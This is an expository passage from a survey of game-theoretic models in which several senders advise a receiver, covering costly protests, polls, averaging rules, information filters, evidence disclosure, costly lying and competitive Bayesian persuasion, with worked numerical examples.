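### Petitions and protests that cost something

Joining a protest takes time and can be risky. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019) find in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* that this time and risk can make a protest more informative.

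Suppose a policymaker will adopt a reform only if the odds that it is right are at least 3 to 1, while the citizens want it if the odds are at least 1 to 1. She sees the turnout at a protest, which includes activists who would come regardless of the evidence. The odds are 3 to 1 at the turnout just large enough to persuade her. An unfavourable private signal halves a citizen's odds to 1.5 to 1, so that citizen still wants the reform. If protesting required no sacrifice, nearly everyone would join whatever their signal, and the policymaker would learn almost nothing from the turnout.

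If protesting is costly, a citizen's signal matters more. Someone with a favourable signal puts the odds at 6 and will bear a higher cost than someone with an unfavourable signal, who puts them at 1.5. Citizens with low costs join whatever their signal, and those with very high costs stay at home. Those in between join only if their signal is favourable, so turnout is larger when the reform is right. In binding elections, by contrast, costs generally reduce the information that voters contribute.

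For the same reason, a protest loses its credibility if citizens care so much about the policy that they hardly notice the cost of joining and all take part. Ekmekci and Lauermann also find that communication can break down suddenly. If turnout is only slightly informative, it is unlikely to change the policymaker's mind, so citizens have less reason to act on their signals, which makes turnout even less informative. Citizens in their main model are altruistic. With less altruism, a protest can remain informative only if there is less noise.

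Petitions and polls can let people support either side. But Ekmekci and Lauermann find that only one of two opposing protests can be informative when the policymaker's bias is large relative to the precision of the citizens' signals. In the reform example, it is the protest in favour. A citizen whose participation could change the decision wants the reform even if his signal is unfavourable, so his signal gives him no reason to join the protest against it. Ekmekci and Lauermann suggest that such asymmetry may be one reason people often protest against new airports and motorways but rarely for them.

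### Polls

When the state and the action are numbers, senders in a large poll are tempted to exaggerate, because each answer moves the receiver's action too little for a sender to worry about exaggerating too much.

Suppose the state $\theta$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and each of $n$ senders independently sees a favourable signal with probability $\theta$. Losses are quadratic, and every sender wants the action to be $b$ higher than the receiver does. If all senders are honest and $k$ signals are favourable, her best action is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. A sender who falsely reports a favourable signal raises it by $1/(n+2)$, which benefits him if the increase is less than $2b$. Honesty is therefore possible only if

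$$\frac{1}{n+2}\ge 2b .$$

A lone sender is honest if his bias is at most 1/6, but two senders are both honest only if their biases are at most 1/8. With a bias of 1/40, up to 18 senders can all be honest. If the receiver polled 19 and took their answers at face value, each would want to exaggerate.

Morgan and Stocken (2008) studied polls of this kind, with two possible signals and two possible answers. They found that the risk of overshooting can keep respondents honest in a small poll, but that more respondents answer according to their biases as the poll grows. When respondents' interests conflict with the policymaker's, she learns only a limited amount however many people she asks. Austen-Smith (1993) had already used two-valued signals and messages to study experts who advise on policy.

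A receiver can face a similar trade-off between honesty and the number of signals when there are several issues. Battaglini (2004) extended his earlier work on such problems to senders with noisy signals. With two unrelated issues, the receiver can again ask each sender only about the one on which he is unbiased, but she then gets just one noisy estimate of each issue. She would like to average it with the other sender's estimate, but that sender is biased on the issue and would exaggerate if she did.

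### Exaggeration under a fixed averaging rule

Many institutions average the reports they receive. LIBOR, formerly a leading benchmark interest rate, was a trimmed average of banks' estimates of what they would pay to borrow, and review sites average their users' ratings. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) studies how people report when they know a fixed rule will average their answers.

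Each of $n$ senders sees a different number $\theta_i$, such as one aspect of a project's quality. The decision equals the average of their reports $s_i$. Sender $i$ wants it to equal the true average plus his bias $k_i$. If nothing limits his report, the best he can do is to add

$$\lambda_i=n k_i+\sum_{j\ne i}E[\theta_j-s_j]$$

to his true number. The term $nk_i$ is exaggeration. He has to shift his report by $n$ times the change he wants, because it counts for only $1/n$ of the average. The sum is counter-exaggeration, which offsets the distortions he expects from the others.

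In one example, sender 1 has a bias of $+1/16$, sender 2 has a bias of $-1/16$, and their numbers are uniform on $[0,1]$. If sender 2 is honest, sender 1 adds 1/8 to his number. Sender 2 then subtracts 1/8 for his own bias and another 1/8 to cancel sender 1's exaggeration. Sender 1 responds by adding 3/8, sender 2 by subtracting 1/2, and so on without end. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies unless something limits the reports.

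Now suppose that reports must lie between 0 and 1. Sender 1 adds $\lambda$ unless this would take him above 1, in which case he reports 1. The limit lowers his average report by $\lambda^2/2$, so he exaggerates by $\lambda-\lambda^2/2$ on average. Sender 2 mirrors him and subtracts $\lambda$, down to a minimum of 0. In equilibrium,

$$\lambda=\frac18+\left(\lambda-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right),$$

which gives $\lambda=1/2$. Each sender shifts his report by eight times his bias, and three quarters of the shift is counter-exaggeration.

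If the true numbers are 0.3 and 0.6, the senders report 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.45, the same as if both had been honest. But if the numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, sender 1 can report only 1, and the average is 0.55 instead of 0.75. He reports 1 whenever his number is above 1/2, so the decision cannot depend on how far above 1/2 his number is. The expected squared error of the decision is 0.013, compared with 0.042 if the rule ignored both reports and always chose 1/2. With biases of $+1/4$ and $-1/4$, sender 1 always reports 1 and sender 2 always reports 0, so the decision is always 1/2, as if the rule ignored both reports.

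A wider scale would not solve the problem. If reports could range from −1 to 2, each sender would shift his by 3/2 instead of 1/2, and every decision would be the same as before. Rausser and colleagues show that, in the main classes of games they solve, extending the scale changes nothing once it covers all the numbers the senders might see, but a narrower scale makes the senders worse off. They also find that the more likely the limits are to cut short a sender's exaggeration, the worse he does. When the limits are symmetric, the senders with the most extreme biases therefore do worst. If only the lower limit binds, the sender who most wants a high decision does best, because nothing stops him from exaggerating.

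## Limiting or dividing what each sender knows

Senders who know less can be more useful to the receiver. In the artwork example, the buyer never trusts a lone seller because he would also sell her a near-perfect fake. Suppose the seller knows from his source whether a piece is a fake but lacks the expertise to tell a near-perfect fake from an obvious one. Selling a fake would then bring him $(1-5)/2=-2$ on average, so he calls a piece an original only when it is one. The buyer believes him, and each of them gets 1/3 instead of nothing.

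### Information filters

Arieli and colleagues use this example in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* to introduce information filters. A filter gives the sender a signal that depends on the state, possibly with some randomness, instead of the state itself. The receiver doesn't see the signal, but she knows how the filter works.

In the product example, the right filter hides the difference between middling and bad products. A seller who knows only that a product is not good expects to lose $(2-1)/2=1/2$ by selling it, so he reports honestly. The buyer gets the full 2/3, twice what she gets from a fully informed seller. The seller's payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/3, because he no longer sells middling products.

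With one sender and two actions, a filter that helps the sender never hurts the receiver. If the receiver already follows a fully informed sender, he gets the action he wants in every state, so no filter can help him. A filter can therefore help him only if she would otherwise ignore him, and she will start to follow him only if she loses nothing by it. She may not gain, however. If the artwork seller could choose the filter, he would have it label one in five near-perfect fakes as originals, and the buyer would only break even.

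A mediator could not have helped in the artwork sale. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that with one sender and two actions, a mediator cannot give either player more than they could get by talking to each other at length. A mediator hears from a seller who already knows the state, so honesty has to be in the seller's interest in every state. With a filter, the seller sees only a signal, so honesty has to be in his interest only on average over the states that produce that signal.

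### Finding the best filter

With one sender and two actions, a filter on what the sender learns needs only two signals, "buy" and "don't buy". The sender can usefully tell the receiver only which action he prefers, so a designer can merge all signals that lead him to prefer the same action. Arieli and colleagues find the filter that is best for the receiver.

1. In states where the two players agree, send the signal for the action both want.
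2. In disagreement states, send the signal for the action the receiver wants. If the sender is willing to go along with both signals, stop.
3. Otherwise, switch disagreement states to the action the sender wants, one at a time. Start with the state in which this costs the receiver least for each unit the sender gains.
4. Stop as soon as the sender is willing to go along with both signals. The last state may need switching only part of the time.
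5. Check that the receiver would follow the sender's advice. If she wouldn't, no filter helps her.

For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be in any of four conditions:

| Condition | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Good | +2 | +1 |
| Outdated | −1 | +2 |
| Scratched | −1 | +1 |
| Bad | −2 | −2 |

If the signal "don't buy" covered the last three conditions, a sale after it would bring the seller $(2+1-2)/3=1/3$ on average, and he would call the product good. Some outdated or scratched products must therefore get the signal "buy". The buyer loses 1 on either kind, but the seller gains 2 from selling an outdated product and only 1 from selling a scratched one, so the procedure switches outdated ones first. Switching half of them is enough, because the seller then gains nothing on average from a sale after "don't buy" ($2\cdot\tfrac12+1-2=0$). The buyer gets $(2-\tfrac12)/4=3/8$.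 A fully informed seller would be worth nothing to her, and if she knew the condition herself she would get 1/2.

The designer needs to randomize the signal in at most one state. If the signal were random in two states, the designer could shift probability from one to the other, leaving the seller's incentives unchanged and the buyer no worse off, until one of the signals was no longer random. Most of the computing time goes into sorting the disagreement states, so the procedure is fast even with very many states.

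### Filters for two or more senders

With two senders who see the same signal, the receiver's best equilibrium always follows one of the four rules for two informed senders, or else she ignores the advice. If she follows one sender and ignores the other, the procedure above gives the best filter. For the rule "buy only if all three want to", let $x_\omega$ be the probability that the filter signals "buy" in state $\omega$, and let $g_i(\omega)$ be what player $i$ gains from a purchase. The best filter solves the linear program

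$$\max_x\ \sum_\omega p(\omega)\,g_r(\omega)\,x_\omega$$

subject to

$$\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,g_1(\omega)\,x_\omega\ge0,\qquad \sum_\omega p(\omega)\,g_2(\omega)\,x_\omega\ge0,\qquad 0\le x_\omega\le1 .$$

The two sums ensure that both senders want a purchase after the signal "buy". No such condition is needed after "don't buy", because one sender's lie has no effect as long as the other is honest. The rule "buy unless none of the three wants to" leads to a similar program.

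Combining a filter with a second sender can achieve what neither achieves alone. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be a working model from firm A, a working model from firm B, or faulty. The buyer gains 1 from a working machine and loses 2 from a faulty one. Each firm gains 2 if she buys its own working model, loses 1 if she buys its competitor's, and gains 1 from repairs if she buys a faulty machine.

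If the firms know exactly which machine it is, the buyer's payoff is zero, because the inequalities for two informed senders require her to buy faulty machines at least as often as either working model. If the firms learn only whether the machine works, each expects to gain $(2-1)/2=1/2$ from the sale of a working machine, so both are willing to recommend one. The buyer buys only if both recommend it, and her payoff is 2/3. With only one firm advising her, even the best filter would give her at most 1/3.

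With three or more equally informed senders, no filter is needed, because the majority rule already gives the receiver as much as she would get if she knew the state. But in that equilibrium each sender tells the truth without having a reason to, and the equilibrium fails if two of three senders collude. A filter can fix both problems. For example, three sellers who can't tell middling products from bad ones want the same decision as the buyer after either signal, so they prefer to tell her the truth even if all three can collude.

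Arieli and colleagues leave open whether their procedure extends to three or more actions and how to efficiently find the best filter for one of several senders.

### When ignorance does not help

A filter works by making the sender uncertain whether he wants the action, so it does not help if he has the same preferences over actions in every state. Whitmeyer (2023), in *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver*, proves that with such preferences, the receiver does at least as well in both her best and her worst equilibrium when the sender knows more. The sender must be indifferent between all the messages he uses, so he is willing to choose among them as a less informed sender would.

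The sender must also really be ignorant, and the receiver must know this. If the artwork seller secretly learned to recognize near-perfect fakes, he would sell them as originals. As long as the buyer still trusted him, his payoff would double to 2/3 and she would lose 4/3 on average. If she suspected this, she would stop buying, and both would again get nothing.

### Filters on a line

When the state and the action are numbers, a filter can make the smallest possible exaggeration too large to be worthwhile. Suppose the state is uniform on $[0,1]$ and the sender has a bias of 1/10. If he knows the state exactly, his direct advice leaves the receiver with an expected loss of 0.0308. If he learns only which fifth of the interval contains the state, he has no reason to lie. In the lowest fifth, for example, the state is 0.1 on average, so his ideal action is 0.2, which is halfway between 0.1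 and 0.3, the actions she takes for the two lowest fifths. He has no reason to lie in the other fifths either, and her loss falls to $0.2^2/12=0.0033$.

She could instead let a fully informed sender choose the action, but her loss would then be $0.1^2=0.01$. Dessein had earlier found that delegation is better than communication when the two players' preferences are not too far apart. Ivanov (2010) showed that communication is better if the receiver can restrict the precision of the expert's information, even though she doesn't learn its content. Filters other than equal intervals can also be useful. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, report that later work by Ambrus and Zhao found that it can help to group states that are not next to each other.

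Jain and Roy limit what the expert knows about his own bias rather than what he knows about the state. In their model, a manager advising headquarters on capacity wants more of it than headquarters does, especially if future demand turns out to be high. Neither side knows future demand, but headquarters can commission a study of it that both will read. The manager then gives advice as if his bias were the average bias implied by the study.

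Suppose the manager's bias will be 0.1 or 0.22 with equal probability. With either bias, he can credibly distinguish two intervals. If the study reveals which bias it is, the loss from imperfect advice is 0.0308 or 0.0692, which averages 0.0500. If it reveals nothing, he speaks as if his bias were 0.16, and the loss is 0.0464. A vague study also makes it harder for headquarters to forecast demand, but headquarters can avoid this by keeping the detailed data to itself. A vague study is not always best, because learning that his bias is small can allow the manager to draw finer distinctions.

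### Giving each sender a different piece

The receiver can rely on senders who each know a different part of the state, instead of hiding part of it from all of them. In an example from Best and colleagues, a chief executive evaluates a new product by consulting a marketing manager, who knows the demand, and a production manager, who knows the costs. Demand and costs are independent, so neither manager's report is evidence about whether the other's is true.

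Suppose each manager's information is low, medium or high, with equal probability, and adds −1, 0 or 1 to the value of the product. The total $\omega$ lies between −2 and 2. If the executive accepts the product, she gets $\omega$ and each manager gets $\omega+3$. If she rejects it, everyone gets 0. With full information she would get 4/9 on average.

The managers want her to accept regardless of the total, so a single manager who knew both pieces would tell her nothing useful and she would get 0. If both managers knew everything, she could get the full 4/9 by accepting only when both reported a positive total. When each knows only his own piece, the most she can get is between 0 and 4/9. The table gives the probability of acceptance under two rules that make both managers willing to report honestly.

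| Reports | Total | Simple rule | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low, or low and medium | −2 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low and high | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both medium | 0 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Medium and high | 1 | 1/3 | 5/7 |
| Both high | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Executive's expected payoff** | | **4/27 ≈ 0.148** | **10/63 ≈ 0.159** |

The simple rule depends only on the reported total. If a manager whose information is low reports honestly, the executive accepts only when the other manager reports "high". The total is then 0 and he gets 3, so his expected payoff is $3/3=1$. If he says "medium" instead and the other reports "medium", she accepts a product whose true total is −1, and he gets 2. If the other reports "high", the reported total is 1, so she accepts with probability only 1/3, whereas she would have accepted for certain had he been honest. His expected payoff in that case is $\tfrac13\cdot3=1$. Overall,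 saying "medium" gives him $(2+1)/3=1$, the same as honesty, and saying "high" would give him only 8/9.

The simple rule deters exaggeration by rejecting many of the best products. A manager who exaggerates may make a poor total look acceptable, but he may also make an acceptable total look too good. A single manager who knew both pieces could avoid this risk, because he could always choose a pair of reports that led to acceptance.

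The optimal rule also depends on which reports make up the total. The executive doesn't care whether she accepts a product with a total of 0, so she can reject some of those with two medium reports without making herself worse off. This makes "medium" a less attractive lie for a manager with low information, so the executive can accept more products with a total of 1. To keep managers with medium information from saying "high", she must then reject every product with two high reports, even though these are the best products.

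### Rejecting what looks too good

Best and colleagues are mainly interested in large populations. They assume that $N$ senders see independent signals $s_i$ with mean 0, and that the state is

$$\omega=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N s_i .$$

Dividing by $\sqrt N$ keeps the variance of the state the same for any number of senders, so a larger population doesn't know more in total and each sender has a smaller share of the information. The receiver gains $\omega+r$ by accepting and each sender gains $\omega+b$, with $b>r$. They disagree when $\omega$ is between $-b$ and $-r$.

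For a fixed number of senders, the best rule may be complicated, as it is with two managers. As the number grows, the best rule approaches a simple one, which is to accept if the reported total lies between two thresholds, $\underline\omega$ and $\overline\omega$, and reject otherwise. Who reported what stops mattering because each sender can infer almost nothing about the others' signals from his own.

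A sender can move the total only slightly, so his report matters only when the total is very close to a threshold. At the lower threshold, exaggerating gets the proposal accepted. At the upper one, it gets an excellent proposal rejected. With a large population, the total is approximately normally distributed. If its variance is 1 and its density is $\phi$, a sender has no reason to exaggerate or understate when

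$$\phi(\underline\omega)\,(\underline\omega+b)=\phi(\overline\omega)\,(\overline\omega+b).$$

For example, let $r=0$ and $b=1$, so that the receiver wants to accept when the total is above 0 and the senders want acceptance when it is above −1. The best thresholds are about −0.51 and 1.96. A total near the upper threshold is about one-sixth as likely as one near the lower threshold, but a sender gains about six times as much from acceptance there (2.96 instead of 0.49), so the two effects of an exaggeration cancel out.

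| Rule | Accepts when the total is | Receiver's payoff, as a share of her payoff with full information |
|---|---|---|
| The senders' favourite | above −1 | 61% |
| The best interval | between −0.51 and 1.96 | 73% |
| The receiver's favourite | above 0 | 100%, but the senders would exaggerate |

The receiver can deter exaggeration with the least loss to herself by rejecting the proposals that everyone likes best, those with very high reported totals. Such totals are rare when everyone is honest, so she loses little by rejecting them. Exaggeration also raises the probability of a high total by a larger proportion than that of a low one. If a sender shifts the total up by 0.01, a reported total of 2 becomes about 2% more likely and a reported total of 4 about 4% more likely. With exaggeration deterred, the receiver can reject many of the poor proposals that the senders would like her to accept.

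In the example, the receiver still loses 15% of her full-information payoff by rejecting the best 2.5% of proposals, and another 12% by accepting proposals between −0.51 and 0. She could avoid nearly all of this loss if she could threaten the senders with a huge penalty in some extremely unlikely event. But the model has no payments, and the worst she can do to the senders is reject a proposal, so she has to reject often enough for it to matter to them.

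A larger population does not help either. The senders disagree with the receiver when the total is between −1 and 0, which happens 34% of the time however many senders there are. If each new sender added information, so that the state were the plain sum of the signals, each with variance 1, the total would fall in that range about 4% of the time with 100 senders and 0.4% of the time with 10,000. The receiver could then adopt the senders' favourite rule and lose almost nothing.

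If the conflict is too large, no rule helps. With $b=1$, a receiver who wants to accept only above about 0.62 does best to reject everything. With few senders and a continuous range of signals, the senders' favourite rule may be the best available, but in a large population the receiver can always improve on it. Best and colleagues also consider groups with different known biases. The receiver then gives more weight to the less biased group, but still rejects when both groups' reports are extremely favourable.

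The same kind of rule can be best when the signals are correlated, as they are for jurors who watch the same trial. Kattwinkel and Winter (2024), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, study jurors who are more eager to convict than the lawmaker. They prove that the lawmaker's best rule convicts only if the number of votes to convict is between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit is necessary if the conflict between the jurors and the lawmaker is large enough and the rule uses the votes at all. They note that ancient Jewish law similarly acquitted a defendant in a death penalty case if the judges unanimously found the defendant guilty.

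A board of nine directors illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a merger is equally likely to be good or bad, and each director's signal is right with probability 2/3. The chair gains 1 from a good merger and loses 1 from a bad one, so she wants at least five favourable signals. The directors gain 1 from a good merger but lose only 1/16 from a bad one, so they need only three. The chair's best rule approves the merger with five to eight votes in favour, approves it 96% of the time with four, and rejects it with all nine. She gets 83% of what she would get by seeing the signals herself, compared with 52% under the directors' favourite rule.

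### Who must be able to commit

The receiver could not apply these rules if she read the reports herself. After two high reports, the executive would know the product was excellent and accept it. More generally, a more favourable message could never make her less likely to accept. Both managers always want acceptance, so whatever they knew, they would send the message most likely to get it, and she would again get 0.

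The receiver must either be able to commit to a rule or have a mediator who keeps the reports secret and only recommends a decision. Best and colleagues show that with two actions, these are equally good for her. In the example with thresholds of −0.51 and 1.96, when the mediator tells her to reject a proposal, she knows that about one in thirteen such proposals is among the very best. But their average total is about −0.9, so she obeys.

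A filter requires someone to control what the sender learns before he speaks. The receiver doesn't have to commit to a decision, because she takes the action that is best for her given what he says.

Dividing information among senders also works only if they don't share it with each other. If the two managers could share what they knew and coordinate their reports, they would always report one "low" and one "high". Under her rule, the executive would then accept every product and get 0, the same as with a single manager who knew everything.

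## Costly lies, checkable evidence and commitment by senders

A promoter who always wants a sale and a rival who never wants one are useless advisers when they can say anything without penalty, but they become useful if they can show the buyer evidence. Suppose both hold the same test report on the product, which either can show her or withhold but neither can forge. The promoter shows her the report if the product is good, and the rival shows it if the product is middling or bad, so she buys only when the product is good and gets the full 2/3.

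The buyer gets this in every equilibrium, because the promoter would show her the report if there were any chance that she would decline a good product, and the rival would show it to her if there were any chance that she would buy a worse one.

A careful buyer doesn't need the rival. If the promoter alone has the report and shows her nothing, she can infer that the product isn't good, because he would have proved it if it were. The rival matters when the buyer doesn't draw such inferences. Suppose the promoter can show her a single page, which proves only that the product is not bad. A buyer who takes the page at face value thinks that good and middling are equally likely, so she buys. She therefore buys every middling product and gets only 1/3. A rival, unlike a second promoter, would show her the rest of the report whenever the product is middling, so she would get 2/3 without having to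 wonder why the promoter stopped at one page.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between senders with sufficiently opposed interests can make up for a receiver's lack of sophistication. In the example, this works because the buyer's advisers are certain to have the evidence and can show it at no cost.

### When evidence costs something to show or to hide

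*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) drops both assumptions. Each sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that he has none, so his silence is ambiguous. Showing evidence may be costly, because preparing it requires lawyers or showing it reveals a trade secret. Hiding it may be costly instead. In 2015, for example, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

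In the model, the state is 0 or 1, and each sender wants to either maximize or minimize the probability the receiver assigns to state 1. The senders' pieces of evidence are independent, given the state. The effect of a second sender then depends on which of the two costs is larger.

- If neither showing nor hiding costs anything, each sender shows exactly the evidence he would show if he were alone. The receiver gains a second source and loses nothing.
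- If hiding is costly, each sender shows at least as much as he would alone, so the receiver gains twice.
- If showing is costly, each sender shows at most as much as he would alone, and the receiver may end up worse off.

A sender expects other people's evidence to move the receiver's belief, on average, towards his own. When showing evidence is costly, a sender who is just willing to stay silent accepts a receiver's belief that is worse for him than his evidence justifies, because he saves the cost. If a second sender is likely to correct part of that error at no cost to the first, silence becomes more attractive. When hiding evidence is costly, the first sender's silence leaves the receiver with a belief that is too favourable to him. A second sender is likely to correct part of that error too, which makes silence less attractive.

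In an example by Kartik and colleagues, two opposed advocates advise a receiver who initially considers the states equally likely. She estimates the state, and her loss is the squared error. Each advocate has evidence with probability 0.8. The evidence proves the state with probability 0.3, and otherwise points to the right state with probability 0.7. Showing it lowers the advocate's payoff by 0.36.

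If the advocate for state 1 is alone, he shows all evidence that favours him, even if weak. Weak evidence raises the receiver's belief to 0.7, which is worth 0.34 to him after the cost, while silence would leave her belief at 0.31. The receiver's expected loss is 0.1864.

Suppose a second advocate argues for state 0 and also shows everything that favours him. When the first advocate has weak evidence for state 1, he thinks his opponent will probably have nothing to show, and that this silence will count in favour of state 1. If he says nothing, he expects the receiver's belief to average 0.38. That is better than the 0.34 he would get by showing his weak evidence, so he withholds it. In the only equilibrium, both advocates show nothing but conclusive proof, and the receiver's loss rises to 0.19. If showing evidence were free, adding the second advocate would have reduced the loss to about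 0.145.

The receiver can do better if showing evidence costs slightly more. At a cost of 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which one advocate never shows evidence. The other then behaves as if he were alone, and the receiver's loss is again 0.1864.

These results depend on the advocates having independent evidence. If there is instead a single piece of evidence, which each of two opposed advocates may or may not have, each shows strictly less than he would alone, even if showing it is free. When both are silent, the receiver must allow that either one may be hiding the evidence, so silence does each of them less harm. Kartik and colleagues point out that some receivers would then rather hear from only one advocate.

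### Lies that cost more the larger they are

In models of costly lying, which fall between cheap talk and unforgeable evidence, a sender can misreport the state but lowers its own payoff by doing so. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two senders with opposed interests who both know the state and report at the same time. The further a sender's report is from the truth, the more its payoff falls.

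Suppose the buyer gains $\theta$ from a purchase, where the state $\theta$ may be negative and is distributed symmetrically around zero. The promoter gains $\theta+1$ from a sale and the rival gains $\theta-1$, so they disagree whenever $\theta$ is between −1 and 1. A report that is $x$ away from the truth reduces the sender's payoff by $x^2$.

The promoter and the rival cannot both always be honest. If the state is −0.01, the promoter can report 0.01 at a cost of only 0.0004. If the state is 0.01, the rival can report −0.01 at the same cost. The buyer sees the same two reports in both cases, so whatever she does rewards one of the lies.

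Full revelation is still possible if the promoter exaggerates by convention. Suppose he reports 1 whenever the state is between 0 and 1, the rival is honest, and the buyer refuses anything the promoter rates below 1. The promoter's report of 1 is credible because, in a negative state, it would cost him more than the sale is worth to him. But the buyer must then decline a product that both senders rate at 0.5. To do so, she would have to believe that the promoter had departed from the convention and that the rival, who opposes the sale, had also lied in its favour. Vaccari finds such beliefs implausible and shows that every equilibrium in which the receiver always makes the right decision depends on them. None of these equilibria survives a small chance that she misreads a report.

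He therefore adds two requirements. First, when the reports conflict, a higher report from either sender must make buying strictly more attractive to the receiver. Second, she must rule out states in which a report would have cost its sender more than he could gain by it. Essentially one equilibrium remains. In the symmetric example, the receiver follows whichever report is further from zero.

In extreme states, both senders tell the truth. To overturn an honest report of 0.39, the rival would have to report slightly less than −0.39. That lie would cost him about 0.61, as much as he would gain by preventing the sale. Above 0.39, the lie would cost more than he could gain, so he tells the truth and the promoter has no need to exaggerate. The same holds below −0.39 with the roles reversed.

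Closer to zero, both senders mix truth and distortion. In state 0.2, the rival gains 0.8 by preventing the sale. If the promoter were always honest, a report just below −0.2 would be enough and would cost the rival only 0.16. So the promoter often exaggerates, although the truth is on his side. If the rival reports $-x$, he pays $(x+0.2)^2$ and wins if the promoter's report is below $x$. In equilibrium this happens with probability

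$$\frac{(x+0.2)^2}{0.8},$$

so the rival's expected gain from any such lie exactly equals its cost. The promoter's reports range from 0.2 to 0.69.

| State | Promoter tells the truth | Rival tells the truth | Buyer makes the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 49% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 80% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 96% | 4% |
| 0.4 or more | 100% | 100% | never |

The buyer makes most of her mistakes when they harm her least. When the state is positive and the rival is honest, she also learns the state's exact value, because the rival would never overstate it.

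Vaccari applies this to courts. Shin (1998) had compared a court that hears two opposed parties with one that investigates for itself. When the parties could hide evidence but not forge it, hearing them was always better. Shin suspected that this result depended on the evidence being unforgeable, and Vaccari confirms it. In his model, if lying has any finite cost, a court that relies on the parties makes some mistakes, so it does better to investigate for itself if its investigation is reliable enough.

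### Whether to add an opposed source

Judging whether the rival is worth having requires comparing this equilibrium with what the buyer would learn from the promoter alone. That could be almost anything, depending on how demanding she is.

Suppose the receiver buys only if the sender reports at least 1. He won't lie that much about a product with negative value, so she always makes the right decision. If she requires only 0.39, he reports 0.39 in every state from −0.39 to 0.39. The average state in that range is zero, so she is just willing to buy. Any threshold between these two is also an equilibrium, and the usual tests for implausible beliefs eliminate none of them. Sanesi and Vaccari note that one could get any ranking of one source against two by choosing a favourable equilibrium for one side and an unfavourable one for the other.

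They therefore apply the same rule to both cases: a report that senders use often must not be more persuasive than reports almost identical to it. Suppose the buyer's standard were 0.6. She would gain on average by buying after a report of 0.6, so under the rule a report of 0.59 should persuade her too. But then the promoter would report 0.59, because it is a smaller lie. This argument fails only for a standard of 0.39, where she is exactly indifferent and a slightly lower report can therefore put her off. The rule selects this least informative equilibrium when there is one source, and the equilibrium that Vaccari had found when there are two opposed sources.

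If the state has a standard normal distribution, the buyer loses about 7.3% of her full-information payoff when she hears only the promoter. Hearing the rival as well reduces the loss to about 1.4%. She buys fewer bad products, although she now sometimes declines a good one. Sanesi and Vaccari prove that the second source always helps the receiver in symmetric cases like this. It also helps in asymmetric cases if its lies are costly enough, however large its bias. As the cost rises, the second source stops lying but can still contradict the first.

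The ranking depends on the rule for choosing equilibria. A buyer who could hold the promoter to a standard close to 1 would learn nearly everything from him, and adding the rival would make her worse off.

Even when the second source helps the receiver, it can lower total welfare, the sum of all three players' payoffs net of lying costs. In a numerical example, the promoter gains $\theta+0.8$ from a sale, the rival gains $\theta-0.1$, and a lie of size $x$ costs the promoter $17.5x^2$. When the promoter is the only source, he reports 0.1 for every state between −0.1 and 0.1, so the buyer also buys products whose value to her is slightly negative. On each of these purchases, she loses at most 0.1 and the rival loses at most 0.2, while the promoter gains at least 0.7 from the sale.

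The three players' combined gain from these purchases is about 0.022 on average, and the promoter's lies cost him 0.019, so total welfare is about 0.003 higher than if the buyer knew the state. A rival whose lies were costly enough would leave the buyer almost fully informed, and this surplus would disappear.

With payoffs and costs of this form, total welfare falls if the promoter's bias is more than three times the rival's and lies are costly enough for both. If the rival's bias is at least as large as the promoter's, a rival with sufficiently costly lies raises both total welfare and the buyer's payoff. Total welfare here includes the promoter's full gain, which makes sense only if that gain is a real benefit and not just money taken from someone else.

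### Senders who commit to what they will reveal

A sender may also have to decide what to reveal before he knows the facts. A drug company that registers a trial in advance, for example, does not know how the trial will turn out. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, study several senders who publicly choose tests of the state at the same time. The receiver sees the results and then acts. (The equilibrium outcomes are the same if each sender sees his own results privately, as long as he can prove them.)

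Suppose a product is good with probability 0.3 and otherwise bad. The buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one. Alone, the promoter would choose a test that every good product and three in seven bad ones pass. A product that passes is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the buyer is just willing to buy it. The promoter makes a sale 60% of the time, and the buyer gains nothing on average.

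If the rival can also choose a test, the buyer learns everything. If the results would leave her unsure, one of the senders would gain from a further test that sometimes changed her mind. That sender is the promoter if she would otherwise not buy, and the rival if she would. In equilibrium, the results therefore leave no doubt, and her expected payoff rises to 0.3.

In general, let $\hat v_i(\mu)$ be sender $i$'s expected payoff when the receiver holds the belief $\mu$, and let $V_i(\mu)$ be the most he could get by revealing more from there. With two or more senders, a set of tests can be an equilibrium outcome if and only if

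$$\hat v_i(\mu)=V_i(\mu)$$

for every sender and every belief that the results can produce. One can therefore check each sender separately.

Full revelation is always an equilibrium when there are at least two senders, even if all of them dislike it, because once one sender reveals everything, the others cannot take it back. The theory therefore compares sets of equilibria. Adding a sender to a group of two or more can eliminate equilibria but never creates new ones. Making the senders' interests less aligned has the same effect. Competing senders also never reveal less than they would if they colluded, unless they are all indifferent between the two outcomes.

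These results depend on a condition that Gentzkow and Kamenica call Blackwell-connectedness: whatever the others reveal, each sender can bring about any more informative outcome on his own. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) report in *Competition in Persuasion* that their companion work on more general tests gives a necessary and sufficient condition for competition never to reduce information, whatever the players want.

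The condition holds when tests are free and a sender can make his test depend on the results of the others' tests, for example by retesting only the products that failed an earlier test. It can fail if the senders' tests have independent errors. The promoter might like to retest the failures, but if he had to retest every product, he could lose sales and might then prefer not to test at all.

Even when the condition holds, more competition doesn't always help the receiver. One equilibrium might reveal how safe a car is and another how much fuel it uses. Neither is more informative than the other, and a buyer who cares mostly about safety could be worse off if more competition moved the senders from the first equilibrium to the second. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe this as a coordination failure among the senders.

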